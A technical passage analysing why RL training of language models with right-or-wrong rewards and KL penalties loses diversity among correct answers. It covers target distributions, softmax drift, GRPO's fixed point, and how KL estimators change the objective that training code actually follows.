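The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* notes, −KL(π‖π_ref) equals H(π) plus the policy's average value of log π_ref(y). The second term favours text that the reference model finds likely, and an extra bonus weakens it relative to the first. Repeating the earlier algebra gives the target

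π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^( β/(β+η) ) · exp( R(y)/(β+η) )

GX-Chen and colleagues derive this for language models, and *FERPO* (2026) reaches the same form for a policy that chooses continuous actions. The pairwise test becomes

log[ π*(y1)/π*(y2) ] = ( β·log[ π_ref(y1)/π_ref(y2) ] + R(y1) − R(y2) ) / ( β + η )

The exponent on the reference model acts like a sampling temperature. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the reference model becomes uniform and drops out when the exponent is zero, and that only its most likely output remains when the exponent is very large. An entropy bonus keeps the exponent between 0 and 1, so it can only flatten the reference distribution. Adding the reference model's log-likelihood to the reward, perhaps to encourage fluent text, raises the exponent above 1. In the running example, adding it with a weight of 0.1, equal to β, doubles the exponent and turns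 the four-to-one ratio between A and B into sixteen to one. The checker would still score A and B equally, but their total rewards would differ.

The next table compares the regularisers on the running example, with every active coefficient set to 0.1. The last column repeats the calculation with B's reward lowered to 0.6.

| Regulariser | A | B | C | B, if it scores 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |
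| Forward KL | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| Reverse KL and entropy | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Entropy only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 0.018 |

The diversity gain in the entropy rows depends on treating A and B as single strings. In the earlier version, method A has 1,000 wordings and method B has three. The entropy bonus evens out probability across strings, so it favours A. With β and η both at 0.1, A's share of the correct answers rises from 80% to 97% and the effective number of methods falls from 1.65 to 1.13, so a bonus intended to increase variety reduces the variety that matters here, which is variety of methods.

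Entropy regularisation without a reference model is even worse for long text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1,500 strings of 300 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. With η at 0.1, a correct string is only 22,000 times as likely as a wrong one, so the target puts almost all its probability on gibberish.

An entropy bonus also does little to spread the target across responses with different rewards. Adding an η of 0.001 to a β of 0.001 only halves the exponent, so a reward gap of 0.1 still produces odds of about 5 × 10^21 to one in favour of the higher-reward response.

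### Is the objective "designed to mode collapse"?

The published version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), states the claim most strongly. Under common settings, "such as low regularization strength and equal verifiable rewards", both kinds of KL penalty tend to specify a target concentrated on a single high-reward region, so the objective itself causes diversity collapse, whatever algorithm optimises it. The two settings call for different conclusions about this claim.

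For graded rewards and a low β, the claim follows directly from the pairwise formula. The most probable answer under the target may not be the best one. If a reward model overrates one of two equally good answers by 0.01 and β is 0.001, the error multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by about 22,000.

The claim also applies to some runs that appear to reward only correctness. A small bonus, such as one for brevity or tidy formatting, gives correct answers different total rewards, and at low β a difference of 0.01 is enough to make the target strongly favour the higher-scoring answers.

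When rewards are equal, the claim fails to explain lost diversity. In the introduction to their first version, GX-Chen and colleagues specify that the correct answers have "vastly different" reference probabilities. Under that condition they are right that the target is lopsided, since a reference model that splits its correct answers 99 to 1 has a target that splits them 99 to 1. But the reference model was already that narrow, whereas a collapse is a loss of variety. They define a multimodal target as one in which every high-reward mode is probable, and a target can fail that absolute standard without being any narrower than the reference model.

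So for right-or-wrong rewards with a KL penalty, the theory predicts that the optimiser is responsible if the trained model's correct answers are less varied than the reference model's on the same prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues' test with two equally correct answers may be an instance, since nearly every ordinary run ended up giving only one of them. The target distribution would favour one answer that strongly only if the reference model already did.

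Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The crossover calculation supports this for unequal rewards, but for equal rewards β needs no tuning because every positive value gives the same distribution over correct answers.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, reach almost the opposite conclusion to GX-Chen and colleagues. They prove that the right-or-wrong target approaches the filtered reference model as β shrinks, and infer that the target does not cause the loss of diversity. They attribute the loss to using reverse KL to approximate the target within a restricted family of models. Their claim about the target follows from the mathematics, but their explanation based on reverse KL is a hypothesis that their experiments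 test only indirectly.

They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof, and tested it on 200 held-out problems. The trained model scored well above the starting model on pass@1, but below it by pass@16. That shortfall would not be optimal under any version of the objective. This run had no KL penalty, so every optimal policy would be right on every attempt, with a pass@k of 100% for any k. Because the test problems were new to the model, though, poor generalisation may account for some of the shortfall.

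Kruszewski and colleagues then fitted policies to the filtered reference model using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Fits near the forward end had the best pass@256, and fits near the reverse end matched ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@1. The intended target was the same throughout, so the differences in coverage must come from how training approached it. This is strong evidence that the objective isn't the sole cause. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that the network was too restricted to represent the target. They leave it to future work to separate two possible explanations: different divergences can lead to different best fits, or they can take training along different paths.

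Their GRPO run with a strong penalty, β = 0.1, improved fewer problems than plain GRPO but kept nearly all the hard ones solvable. The target does not explain why it improved fewer, because the optimum at this β can still be far from the starting model. Under the formula, if the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the target solves it 96% of the time. So if the code followed the stated objective, perfect training would have made almost every solvable training problem easy and kept the mix of correct proofs intact.

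## Training dynamics when correct answers score the same

With right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0, the objective does not depend on how probability is divided among the correct answers. In the running example, moving probability from A to B leaves J unchanged at every stage of training, not only at the optimum. If such a run loses B, the cause is how training updates the weights to increase J.

### How a common answer pulls ahead

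Lochab and colleagues describe the collapse as a cycle of four steps. Their policy is a softmax over answers, where each "answer" stands for a whole method. Answer i has an adjustable number z_i, called a logit, and its probability is p_i = exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_k).

The cycle starts with unequal sampling. In a group of K answers, a method with probability p appears K·p times on average. With K = 8, a group in the running example contains an average of 4.8 A answers and 1.2 B answers, and 27% of groups contain no B at all.

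The update then magnifies the inequality. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so each logit moves by the learning rate times the answer's advantage times the number of copies in the group. For the group of five As, one B and two Cs, with a learning rate of 0.1, A's logit rises by 0.29, B's rises by 0.06 and C's falls by 0.35. The new probabilities are 0.70, 0.14 and 0.16. B's probability fell from 0.15 to 0.14, even though B was correct and had a positive advantage, because A's logit rose more.

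The ratio would widen even if no sample were unlucky and every group held exactly four As for each B. This is because adding to a logit multiplies the probability, and the more common answer gets the larger addition.

Repeating the update makes the ratio drift. For two correct answers with a shared advantage A⁺, the expected change per update is

Δ log(p_A/p_B) = η·A⁺·K·(p_A − p_B)

Lochab and colleagues conclude that the collapse accelerates, because a wider gap produces a larger change. That conclusion would follow if A⁺ stayed fixed, but A⁺ shrinks as the model improves. In a group of eight answers, A⁺ is 0.58 when six are correct, 0.38 when seven are, and zero when all eight are.

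An answer much rarer than 1/K is missing from most groups. If B has a probability of 1%, it appears in about 8% of groups of eight. Lochab and colleagues are not quite right to argue that an unsampled answer can only lose probability, or to call the loss irreversible.

Suppose a group contains only As and Cs. For a small step, B's probability falls if A is more probable than C, but rises if C is more probable, because pushing down a common wrong answer frees probability for everything else. On a hard problem, a rare correct answer can therefore become more probable without appearing in the group, but its share among the correct answers always falls.

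As for irreversibility, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studies a simpler softmax update that uses one sample at a time and no group average. It proves that no answer's probability can shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, so training samples every answer infinitely often. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that this algorithm never settles into sampling one answer forever, whatever the constant learning rate. But a finite run may never benefit from either guarantee. If B's probability is 0.0001, it appears in about one in 1,250 groups of eight, and even then its advantage is small if the model is nearly always right.

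### Collapse with an arbitrary winner

Lochab and colleagues tested the cycle on a policy small enough to observe completely. The policy chose among 20 outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, using five random seeds for each.

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which output won | Effective number of correct outputs, start to end |
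|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial favourite, in all five runs | 2.6 to 1.2 |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial favourite, in all five runs | 3.0 to 1.4 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output in three runs, each of the others in one | Starts at 3.0 and collapses in every run |

The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout.

The equal start is the most informative for diagnosis. The three outputs have the same reward and the same initial probability, so neither the objective nor the starting policy favours any of them. An exact gradient would have kept the three-way tie, but sampling noise broke it and the update amplified whichever output got ahead. If the winner changes with the seed, that is strong evidence that the objective did not cause the collapse. Getting the same winner every time is much weaker evidence that it did, because even the mild 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 starting imbalance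 produced the same winner in all five runs.

Lochab and colleagues compare this to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The comparison is loose because a standard urn settles at a random mixture of colours, usually with plenty of each, while softmax updates push towards a single answer.

Noise can also concentrate a policy without the rich-get-richer drift. Suppose a policy gives only A and B, and training rewards each sampled answer without subtracting the average reward. Sampling A raises log(p_A/p_B) by 2η·p_B, and sampling B lowers it by 2η·p_A. These changes average to zero, so the log-ratio follows a random walk. Its typical step shrinks as either answer approaches certainty, so a policy that has nearly collapsed tends to stay that way for a long time. GRPO avoids this problem because every advantage is zero in a group of eight correct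 answers, so the group produces no update.

### Is collapse built into expected return?

Sinha and colleagues make the much stronger claim that collapse follows from maximising expected return itself, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their proof uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent with very small steps and no sampling noise.

The proof needs only one property of the softmax. Raising z_i raises log p_i by 1 − p_i and lowers the log-probability of every other answer by p_i. Applying this to J = Σ p_k·R_k gives

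dz_i/dt = p_i·(R_i − R̄) = p_i·a_i

Here R̄ is the policy's average reward and a_i is the advantage. The log of a ratio of softmax probabilities is the difference between the logits, so

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

In the running example R̄ is 0.75, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.25. The log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.1125. More generally, if the policy answers correctly with probability Z, the rate for two correct answers is (1 − Z)·(p_A − p_B).

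The factor 1 − Z is the error rate. A and B diverge only while the model still makes mistakes, because correct answers score above the average only then. If q_A and q_B are their shares of the correct answers, they diverge at a rate of Z·(1 − Z)·(q_A − q_B). For fixed shares, this rate is highest when the model is right half the time.

Does the drift stop early enough to save B? With three answers the equations have an exact solution. Writing r for the ratio p_A/p_B,

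(r − 1)³·(r + 1)/r² = c·Z/(1 − Z)

where the starting point fixes c, here at 2.81. Time in the table is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

| Error rate | Ratio of A to B | B's share of correct answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (start) | 4.0 | 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 14% | 5 |
| 1% | 18 | 5.3% | 56 |
| 0.1% | 54 | 1.8% | 520 |
| 0.01% | 169 | 0.6% | 5,100 |

Sinha and colleagues are right that B's share goes to zero in the limit for this kind of training. The drift shrinks, but so slowly that its total grows without bound. They are wrong about the speed, because the ratio here grows roughly with the square root of time, not exponentially. By the last row, B's share of the correct answers has fallen by a factor of 34, while the probability of C, the wrong answer, has fallen by a factor of 2,500.

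Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, multiplies every logit's update by the same number. With large groups, this changes only the time column. The policy goes through the same ratios but reaches an error rate of 0.1% after about 32 units of time instead of 520.

### When training stops

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a softmax policy attains an unregularised optimum only in the limit, as some of its parameters go to infinity. Every real run therefore stops before reaching the optimum at the end of the table.

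Stopping time therefore acts as an implicit regulariser. Stopping the running example at 10% error leaves B at 14% of the correct answers, while continuing to 0.1% error leaves it at less than 2%. At β = 0, the later policy scores higher on the objective only because it is more accurate.

Standard convergence theory tracks the error rate, so it doesn't show how much of B survives. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) derives a lower bound on the gradient that covers several equally good actions, but the bound depends on their total probability, not on how it is divided among them. The analysis then assumes a single best action for simplicity. Mei and colleagues' proof that their sampled algorithm converges also assumes that no two actions have the same average reward.

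*Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) identifies ties between optimal actions as a difficulty. Its convergence rate requires a unique optimal policy, and it questions whether the only earlier rate for softmax policies holds when there is more than one. The difficulty arises when training concentrates on one optimal action at the expense of another. Because both actions are optimal, this matters only if the goal includes diversity as well as reward.

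### An update that keeps the ratio

The claim that collapse occurs whatever the algorithm fails on a standard counterexample. Natural-gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's distribution, not by how much it changes the logits. For a softmax policy this removes the factor p_i from the update:

dz_i/dt = R_i

After t updates with learning rate η, the policy is

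π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp(η·t·R(y))

and therefore

log[ π_t(A)/π_t(B) ] = log[ π_0(A)/π_0(B) ] + η·t·( R(A) − R(B) )

With equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio stays constant. In the running example, the policy reaches 1% error at ηt = 3.5 with the ratio of A to B still at four to one. Ordinary softmax ascent maximises the same expected return from the same starting policy, but by that point its ratio has risen to 18 to one.

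Sinha and colleagues state in their abstract that the log-ratio between two outcomes evolves linearly in their reward difference. This is true of natural-gradient ascent and implies no drift between equally rewarded outcomes. Their theorem, however, is about ordinary softmax ascent, where the update contains the extra factor p_i. The rich-get-richer effect therefore comes from the update rule, and expected return does not counteract it.

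Stopping natural-gradient ascent at time t gives exactly the target distribution for a KL penalty with β = 1/(ηt) and the starting policy as the reference model. This equivalence holds only for the natural-gradient update. Ordinary softmax ascent follows a different path, and stopping it early limits the loss of diversity but doesn't prevent it.

All of this assumes exact updates. Estimating a natural-gradient step from samples requires dividing by each answer's probability, which makes the estimate very noisy for rare answers. The estimated step preserves the ratio on average, but a given run could still lose B by chance.

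### Which answers share a logit

A language model doesn't have one logit per method, and this changes what the theory predicts. Suppose each wording had its own independent logit in the version of the example where method A has 1,000 equally likely wordings and method B has three. Each wording of A has a probability of 0.0006, and each wording of B has 0.05. The update favours common strings, so B would gain on A even though B is the less common method, and the log-ratio of A to B would fall at a rate of about 0.012.

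A real network lies somewhere between these cases, since different wordings of the same method share most of the weights that produce them. In a small experiment by Sinha and colleagues where such sharing matters, a policy moved across a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one endpoint and 7 to the other. The policy, trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, reached both endpoints early in training but then collapsed onto the one with 35 paths, where nearly all of its samples ended.

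The bonus alone can't account for that result. If it rewards entropy over whole paths, all successful paths are equally likely at the optimum. Since 35 of the 42 successful paths lead to the favoured endpoint, that endpoint would get 83% of the probability. The optimiser causes the further increase to nearly 100%.

Sharing also operates between prompts, and this probably matters more for large models. Lochab and colleagues trained their language models on 10,000 problems for two epochs, with eight answers per problem in each epoch. Each problem contributed only 16 answers, so a cycle that needs hundreds of updates on one prompt, as in their 20-output experiment, could not develop. If the same mechanism operates at full scale, it must act on habits that many prompts share, such as trying algebra before geometry.

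Ding (2026) gives some support for this in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a study of label-free training, in which the model samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that agree with the majority. In Ding's mathematical model, when a problem is trained alone, its answer distribution concentrates on the current majority answer and then stops changing. Problems that share a parameter can instead pull one another to a common answer, and a larger training set gives that shared drift more time to build up. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small Transformer, the collapse disappeared.

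Unlike the case here, majority-vote training gives the highest reward when all the samples agree, so a collapsed policy is optimal and the objective causes the collapse. But the coupling between prompts doesn't depend on that reward. Ding reports that Fan and colleagues (2026) studied training with reference answers and found that finite batches bias learning towards the modes they happen to contain, and that collapse spreads between related queries. Their analysis covers a single update on a pair of queries, so it doesn't show how far collapse spreads over a full run.

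Coupling also makes the factor 1 − Z less reassuring. A solved problem stops generating updates of its own, but updates from unsolved problems still change the weights that produce its answers.

### A small penalty gives a varied but weakly enforced target

Any β above zero ends the indifference. The objective again has a unique optimum, with A and B at four to one, and the flow equation changes too. The reward R_i becomes

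g_i = R_i − β·log( p_i/π_ref(i) )

and each logit moves at the rate p_i·(g_i − ḡ), where ḡ is the policy's average of g. Everything stops only when all the g_i are equal, which happens only at the target π*. Exact gradient ascent therefore ends at the varied target, even though the factor p_i is still there. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' statement that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation. They add the qualification "as long as the objective remains expected return", but an objective with a KL penalty is no longer expected return alone.

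Reaching the target in theory is one thing, and reaching it within a training budget is another. Once the model makes almost no mistakes, the ratio obeys

d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = −2β·s·(1 − s)·[ log(p_A/p_B) − log 4 ]

where s is A's share. The bracket measures how far the ratio has strayed from four to one. Two things weaken the pull back: β itself, and the product s·(1 − s), which is close to zero after a collapse. So the penalty pulls least when B most needs it.

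Suppose A makes up 99% of the correct answers. The next table shows when the penalty's pull becomes stronger than the rich-get-richer drift, and how long closing the gap would take at the initial speed. The last column gives the penalty, in units of reward, for losing B completely, β·log(1/0.8).

| β | Error rate below which the penalty wins | Time to close the gap | Cost of full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
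| 0.1 | about 1% | about 500 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | about 0.007% | about 50,000 | 0.0002 |

At β = 0.1, the correction takes about as long as ordinary ascent needed to get the error rate down to 0.1%. At β = 0.001, it takes about a hundred times longer, and most developers would have stopped the run long before then.

Sampling makes the problem worse. If a policy is right 99% of the time, measuring its success rate with a standard error of 0.0002 takes about 200,000 sampled answers. And if the penalty is part of the reward, every answer in a group made up entirely of As gets the same reward and the same penalty, so subtracting the group average leaves zero and provides no signal that B is missing.

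A run with a small β can therefore have a varied target and still collapse much as an unpenalised run does. This would explain why Dymetman's policies collapsed under exact gradients when β was small. It would also explain why starting from a solution trained at a moderate β helped, since at that β the penalty dominates before B becomes rare. The same effect may also explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with two equally correct answers often kept only one.

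Both camps are therefore partly right. The regularised objective scores the varied policy higher, so a collapse at β = 0.001 counts as optimiser-driven. But the difference is so small that blaming the optimiser can mislead. A team that responds by training for longer may wait a very long time for diversity to recover, and raising β mid-run would probably do more. With right-or-wrong rewards, raising β strengthens the pull towards the target and increases the probability the target gives to wrong answers, but leaves its mix of correct answers unchanged.

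*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai et al., 2025) studied this regularised case. According to Lochab and colleagues' summary, training is biased in which answers it selects and how strongly it reinforces them, and these biases amplify the reference model's existing imbalance among correct answers despite the KL penalty. If the reward is only right or wrong, the target preserves that imbalance exactly at every β, so any amplification is a departure from the target.

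### Entropy loss and the covariance account

Entropy falls sharply in many of these runs. Lochab and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues (2025) attribute the fall to a positive covariance between an answer's probability and its advantage. If the answers the model already favours also tend to score above average, reinforcing them concentrates the distribution on them.

The softmax makes this easy to derive. When the logits move at rates ż_i, the entropy H changes at the rate

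dH/dt = −Cov( log p, ż )

with the covariance taken over the policy's own answers. Under natural-gradient ascent ż_i can be replaced by the advantage a_i, which gives the covariance account directly. Under ordinary ascent ż_i is p_i·a_i.

In the running example the covariance is positive in both cases, and entropy falls at a rate of 0.11 under natural-gradient ascent and 0.05 under ordinary ascent. Natural-gradient ascent keeps the ratio of A to B at four to one, even though its faster fall in entropy makes it look like the greater threat to diversity. All the entropy it removes comes from making the wrong answer rarer. Over the whole run, it lowers entropy from 0.94 to 0.50 with no loss of variety among correct answers.

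The covariance explains why entropy falls, but it can't show whether the model is producing fewer errors or using fewer correct methods. The entropy of the correct answers alone, with their shares rescaled to sum to 1, is a better measure. Natural-gradient ascent leaves it constant, while ordinary ascent lowers it at an initial rate of 0.025.

Lochab and colleagues also cite Plyusov and colleagues (2026), who found that prompts with high success rates drive the strongest concentration among correct answers. This seems to conflict with a drift that peaks at a 50% success rate, but both could hold if the drift accumulates. A prompt that the model now solves 95% of the time may have passed through the whole range where the ratio moves fastest, so it shows the most concentration even though little further drift is occurring. Coupling between prompts could produce the same pattern.

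### Collapse onto one strategy in large runs

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* extends this kind of analysis from toy policies to language models. It groups answers into strategies by how they respond to one another's updates, then derives how each strategy's total probability changes. Its central theorem covers GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO. If test accuracy stays between 0 and 1, it is highly likely that, after a short initial period, one strategy holds nearly all the probability on a given prompt until the number of updates reaches about 1/η.

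The theorem requires the answer length to be much greater than 1 and much less than 1/η, and the cube of the length to be much greater than 1/η. A learning rate of one in a million and answers of 2,000 tokens satisfy these conditions comfortably. The proof leaves out the KL penalty, which the paper treats separately.

The theorem also relies on no two strategies having the same "fitness", meaning their average advantage after clipping and other corrections. The paper argues that an exact tie has probability zero because fitness varies continuously, and allows exceptions for exact symmetries. That argument is weak for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. By the paper's own formulas, an unclipped answer's expected advantage depends only on whether the answer is correct. Two strategies that always succeed are therefore exactly tied, and the theorem doesn't predict which will win, or that either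 will.

The theorem does describe competition between strategies of different reliability, which is surely more common. Suppose method A succeeds on 90% of attempts and method B on 70%. At β = 0 the objective does not penalise B, since a policy could learn to produce only B's successful solutions. At a small positive β the target multiplies each method's reference probability by its success rate, so a four-to-one ratio in favour of A becomes about five to one.

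Training may behave differently if it can change how often the model uses a strategy faster than it can improve that strategy. The paper's proof assumes this by holding the mix of answers within each strategy fixed while the strategies compete. B then has a fixed average reward of 0.7 and competes with a strategy that averages 0.9. If a KL-regularised optimum used those averages as the rewards, the odds against B would be 30 to one at β = 0.1, and B would be virtually gone at β = 0.001.

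This matters for the paper's theorem that a large enough reward gap between strategies outweighs any fixed KL penalty. If the gap comes from averaging over a strategy's successes and failures, it exists in the simplified problem, where strategies can't improve, but not in the original objective over individual answers.

In the experiments, the accuracy of Qwen and Phi models rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. This happened under GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and also under GRPO with either a KL penalty or a penalty based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL. Distinct strategies also became hard to elicit with prompts that asked for particular methods.

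The objective can't explain such a collapse on the training problems, just as it can't explain a falling pass@k there. But the paper measures accuracy on separate test problems, so part of the drop could be a failure to generalise.

The paper explains the drop through a second theorem, which sets a minimum number of usable strategies for a given accuracy. Training keeps removing strategies until fewer than this minimum remain, and accuracy falls. The researchers tested models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all of them met the minimum. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that falling below the minimum causes the drop.

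Better evidence comes from a warning signal that the researchers tracked during training. It measures how much the answers in a group push the model's output layer in the same direction, and equals 1 when the pushes are unrelated. They set the alarm threshold at 1.013, based on Qwen models before RLVR. In the GRPO run they plotted in detail, the signal crossed this threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell. It also rose before the drop with the other algorithms. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, concentration need not lower accuracy, which the paper attributes to there being only four possible answers, so a stable accuracy curve does not guarantee that a model has kept its methods.

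Adding the KL penalty to GRPO made little difference to the scores. Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition and 40.0% on the 2025 one, both with and without the penalty. This is consistent with a weakly enforced target, provided the code applied the penalty as the formula states it.

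## When the code follows a different objective from the one stated

Several diagnoses so far have assumed that the code optimises the objective as written, but training code often does not. Its updates may converge to a distribution other than π*, or may not converge at all, so even a perfectly executed run would miss π*. Anyone who compared the finished model with π* would then wrongly blame the optimiser, and longer training would at best bring the model closer to the wrong distribution.

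The nominal objective is the formula in the paper or the configuration file. The implemented objective is what the average update increases. A fixed point is a policy that the average update leaves unchanged. The implemented update may have a different fixed point from the nominal objective, or none.

### Estimating the KL penalty

Nobody can compute KL(π‖π_ref) over every possible answer, so training code estimates it from sampled answers. Three estimators are common:

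K1 = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

K2 = ½·[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]²

K3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

K1 is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative for any answer that has become rarer. K2 is slightly biased. K3 adds a term to K1 that averages zero, which makes the estimate non-negative and usually less noisy. For example, if B's probability has fallen from 0.15 to 0.05, K1 for a sampled B is −1.10 and K3 is 0.90.

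Training uses the gradient of the penalty, however, and a good estimate of the penalty can have a bad gradient. A change in the weights alters both the estimate for each answer and the chance of sampling that answer:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K·∇log π(y)]

Code that puts the estimate K in the loss and differentiates it computes only E[∇K]. If it instead subtracts K from the reward as a fixed number, it computes only E[K·∇log π(y)].

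Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the consequences for K1 and K3, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. The middle column treats a whole answer as a single choice.

| Estimator and placement | Penalty enforced on average | Training result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Stable |
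| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse of accuracy at every β |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the average gradient of the penalty is exactly zero, so a developer who sets β to 0.1 gets extra noise but no penalty. If the run then stops producing one of two equally correct answers, the objective the code follows does not determine that outcome, although the configuration file implies a unique target.

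Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and variance caused the collapse with K3 in the reward, but the formula in the table points to a more specific cause. The implemented objective rewards a larger KL(π_ref‖π), which grows without limit as the policy's probability for B approaches zero. The objective therefore has no maximum, and the policy can raise its score indefinitely by making B ever less likely.

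GRPO popularised putting K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this penalises the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), instead of the intended reverse KL. (They use the two names the other way round.) In their simulations with 100 possible answers, the policy converged to the forward-KL target and stayed far from π*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, says that nearly every GRPO implementation contains this error.

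The choice of target can reverse a diagnosis. In the earlier case where a reward model scores B at 0.6, the textbook target gives B 0.5% and the forward-KL target gives it 3.2%. A trained policy that gives B 1% looks slightly more varied than the textbook target, but B has lost more than two thirds of its probability under the implemented objective's target. With equal rewards, the two targets agree on the ratio of A to B, so using the wrong one matters much less.

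K3 in the loss also lacks the main practical advantage of a true forward-KL penalty, which is that its samples come from the reference model and so keep including B. The code computes K3 on the policy's own answers, so almost all of the pull towards a lost B comes from the rare times the policy samples it. At a probability of 0.0001, B is missing from nearly every group, and each rare appearance carries a weight of 1,500. The pull is correct on average, but the policy may never sample B in a short run.

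Real code also applies the penalty token by token. Tang and Munos point out that differentiating each token's penalty separately ignores how that token changes the penalties on later ones. With K3, the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers. This can slightly change the proportions of different answers, even when they earn the same reward. Suppose the reference model picks each of two methods half the time, then finishes correctly 90% of the time with one and 50% with the other. With β at 0.1 and no GRPO normalisation, the textbook target splits the correct answers 64 to 36. Setting the average token-level K3 update to zero gives about 60 to 40, a difference too small to explain why a method would disappear.

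How much the estimator matters in practice seems to depend on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β at 0.001, K3 in the loss gave nearly the same curve of reward against KL as a correct estimator. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a target much further from its starting point, K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

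Shah and colleagues found larger differences. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. K1 in the reward also gave lower entropy, which might be mistaken for a loss of diversity if entropy were the only measure. Based on the targets, entropy should be lower even if no solution method is lost, because the forward-KL target leaves far more probability on wrong answers.

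*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows another error in GRPO's penalty, which omits a necessary correction when an earlier version of the policy generated the answers. In that case, all four placements in the table are biased.

### GRPO's fixed point

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but leaves the penalty undivided. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the policy at which this update comes to rest, ignoring clipping. For large groups it satisfies

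π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − ( R(y) − R̄ )/( β·σ ) )

R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π, so the policy appears on both sides of the equation. The textbook target multiplies each reference probability by exp(R(y)/β) (exponential tilting). K3 instead gives GRPO's fixed point the form of the forward-KL target, with β·σ in place of β.

The penalty therefore weakens during training. With right-or-wrong rewards, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. A nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 when the policy is right half the time and like 0.01 when it is right 99% of the time. Vojnovic and Yun describe this as an effect of concentrating on a single output. The effect is slightly broader, because σ measures the spread of rewards rather than answers, so it is also small when a policy divides its probability between many correct answers.

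In the running example, GRPO's fixed point gives a correct answer 99.94% of the time and has an effective β of 0.0025. The ratio of A to B stays at four to one because their rewards are equal, so the normalisation does not explain the loss of a tied answer.

The result differs when the rewards are unequal. The table gives the lower-scoring answer's share at each update's fixed point, for two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, with β = 0.1.

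| How the code applies the penalty | Rewards 0.01 apart | Rewards 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (textbook target) | 47.5% | 0.005% |
| K3 in the loss, advantages not divided by σ | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| K3 in the loss, advantages divided by σ (GRPO) | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Exact reverse KL, outside the division by σ | 0% | 0% |
| K1 in the loss | 0% | 0% |

Under GRPO, the ranking of the answers matters but the size of the gap does not, because dividing by σ cancels it. The group size also moves the fixed point. Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two gives the lower-scoring answer a probability of 4.8% at either gap.

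This could easily matter in runs that add a small bonus to a correctness reward. Suppose a brevity bonus gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.99 in the running example, with C still at 0. The textbook target gives B 18% of the probability, but GRPO's fixed point gives it about 3%. While C is common, the wrong answers account for most of σ and the bonus has little effect. Once C has almost disappeared, σ is tiny and dividing by it magnifies the difference between A and B.

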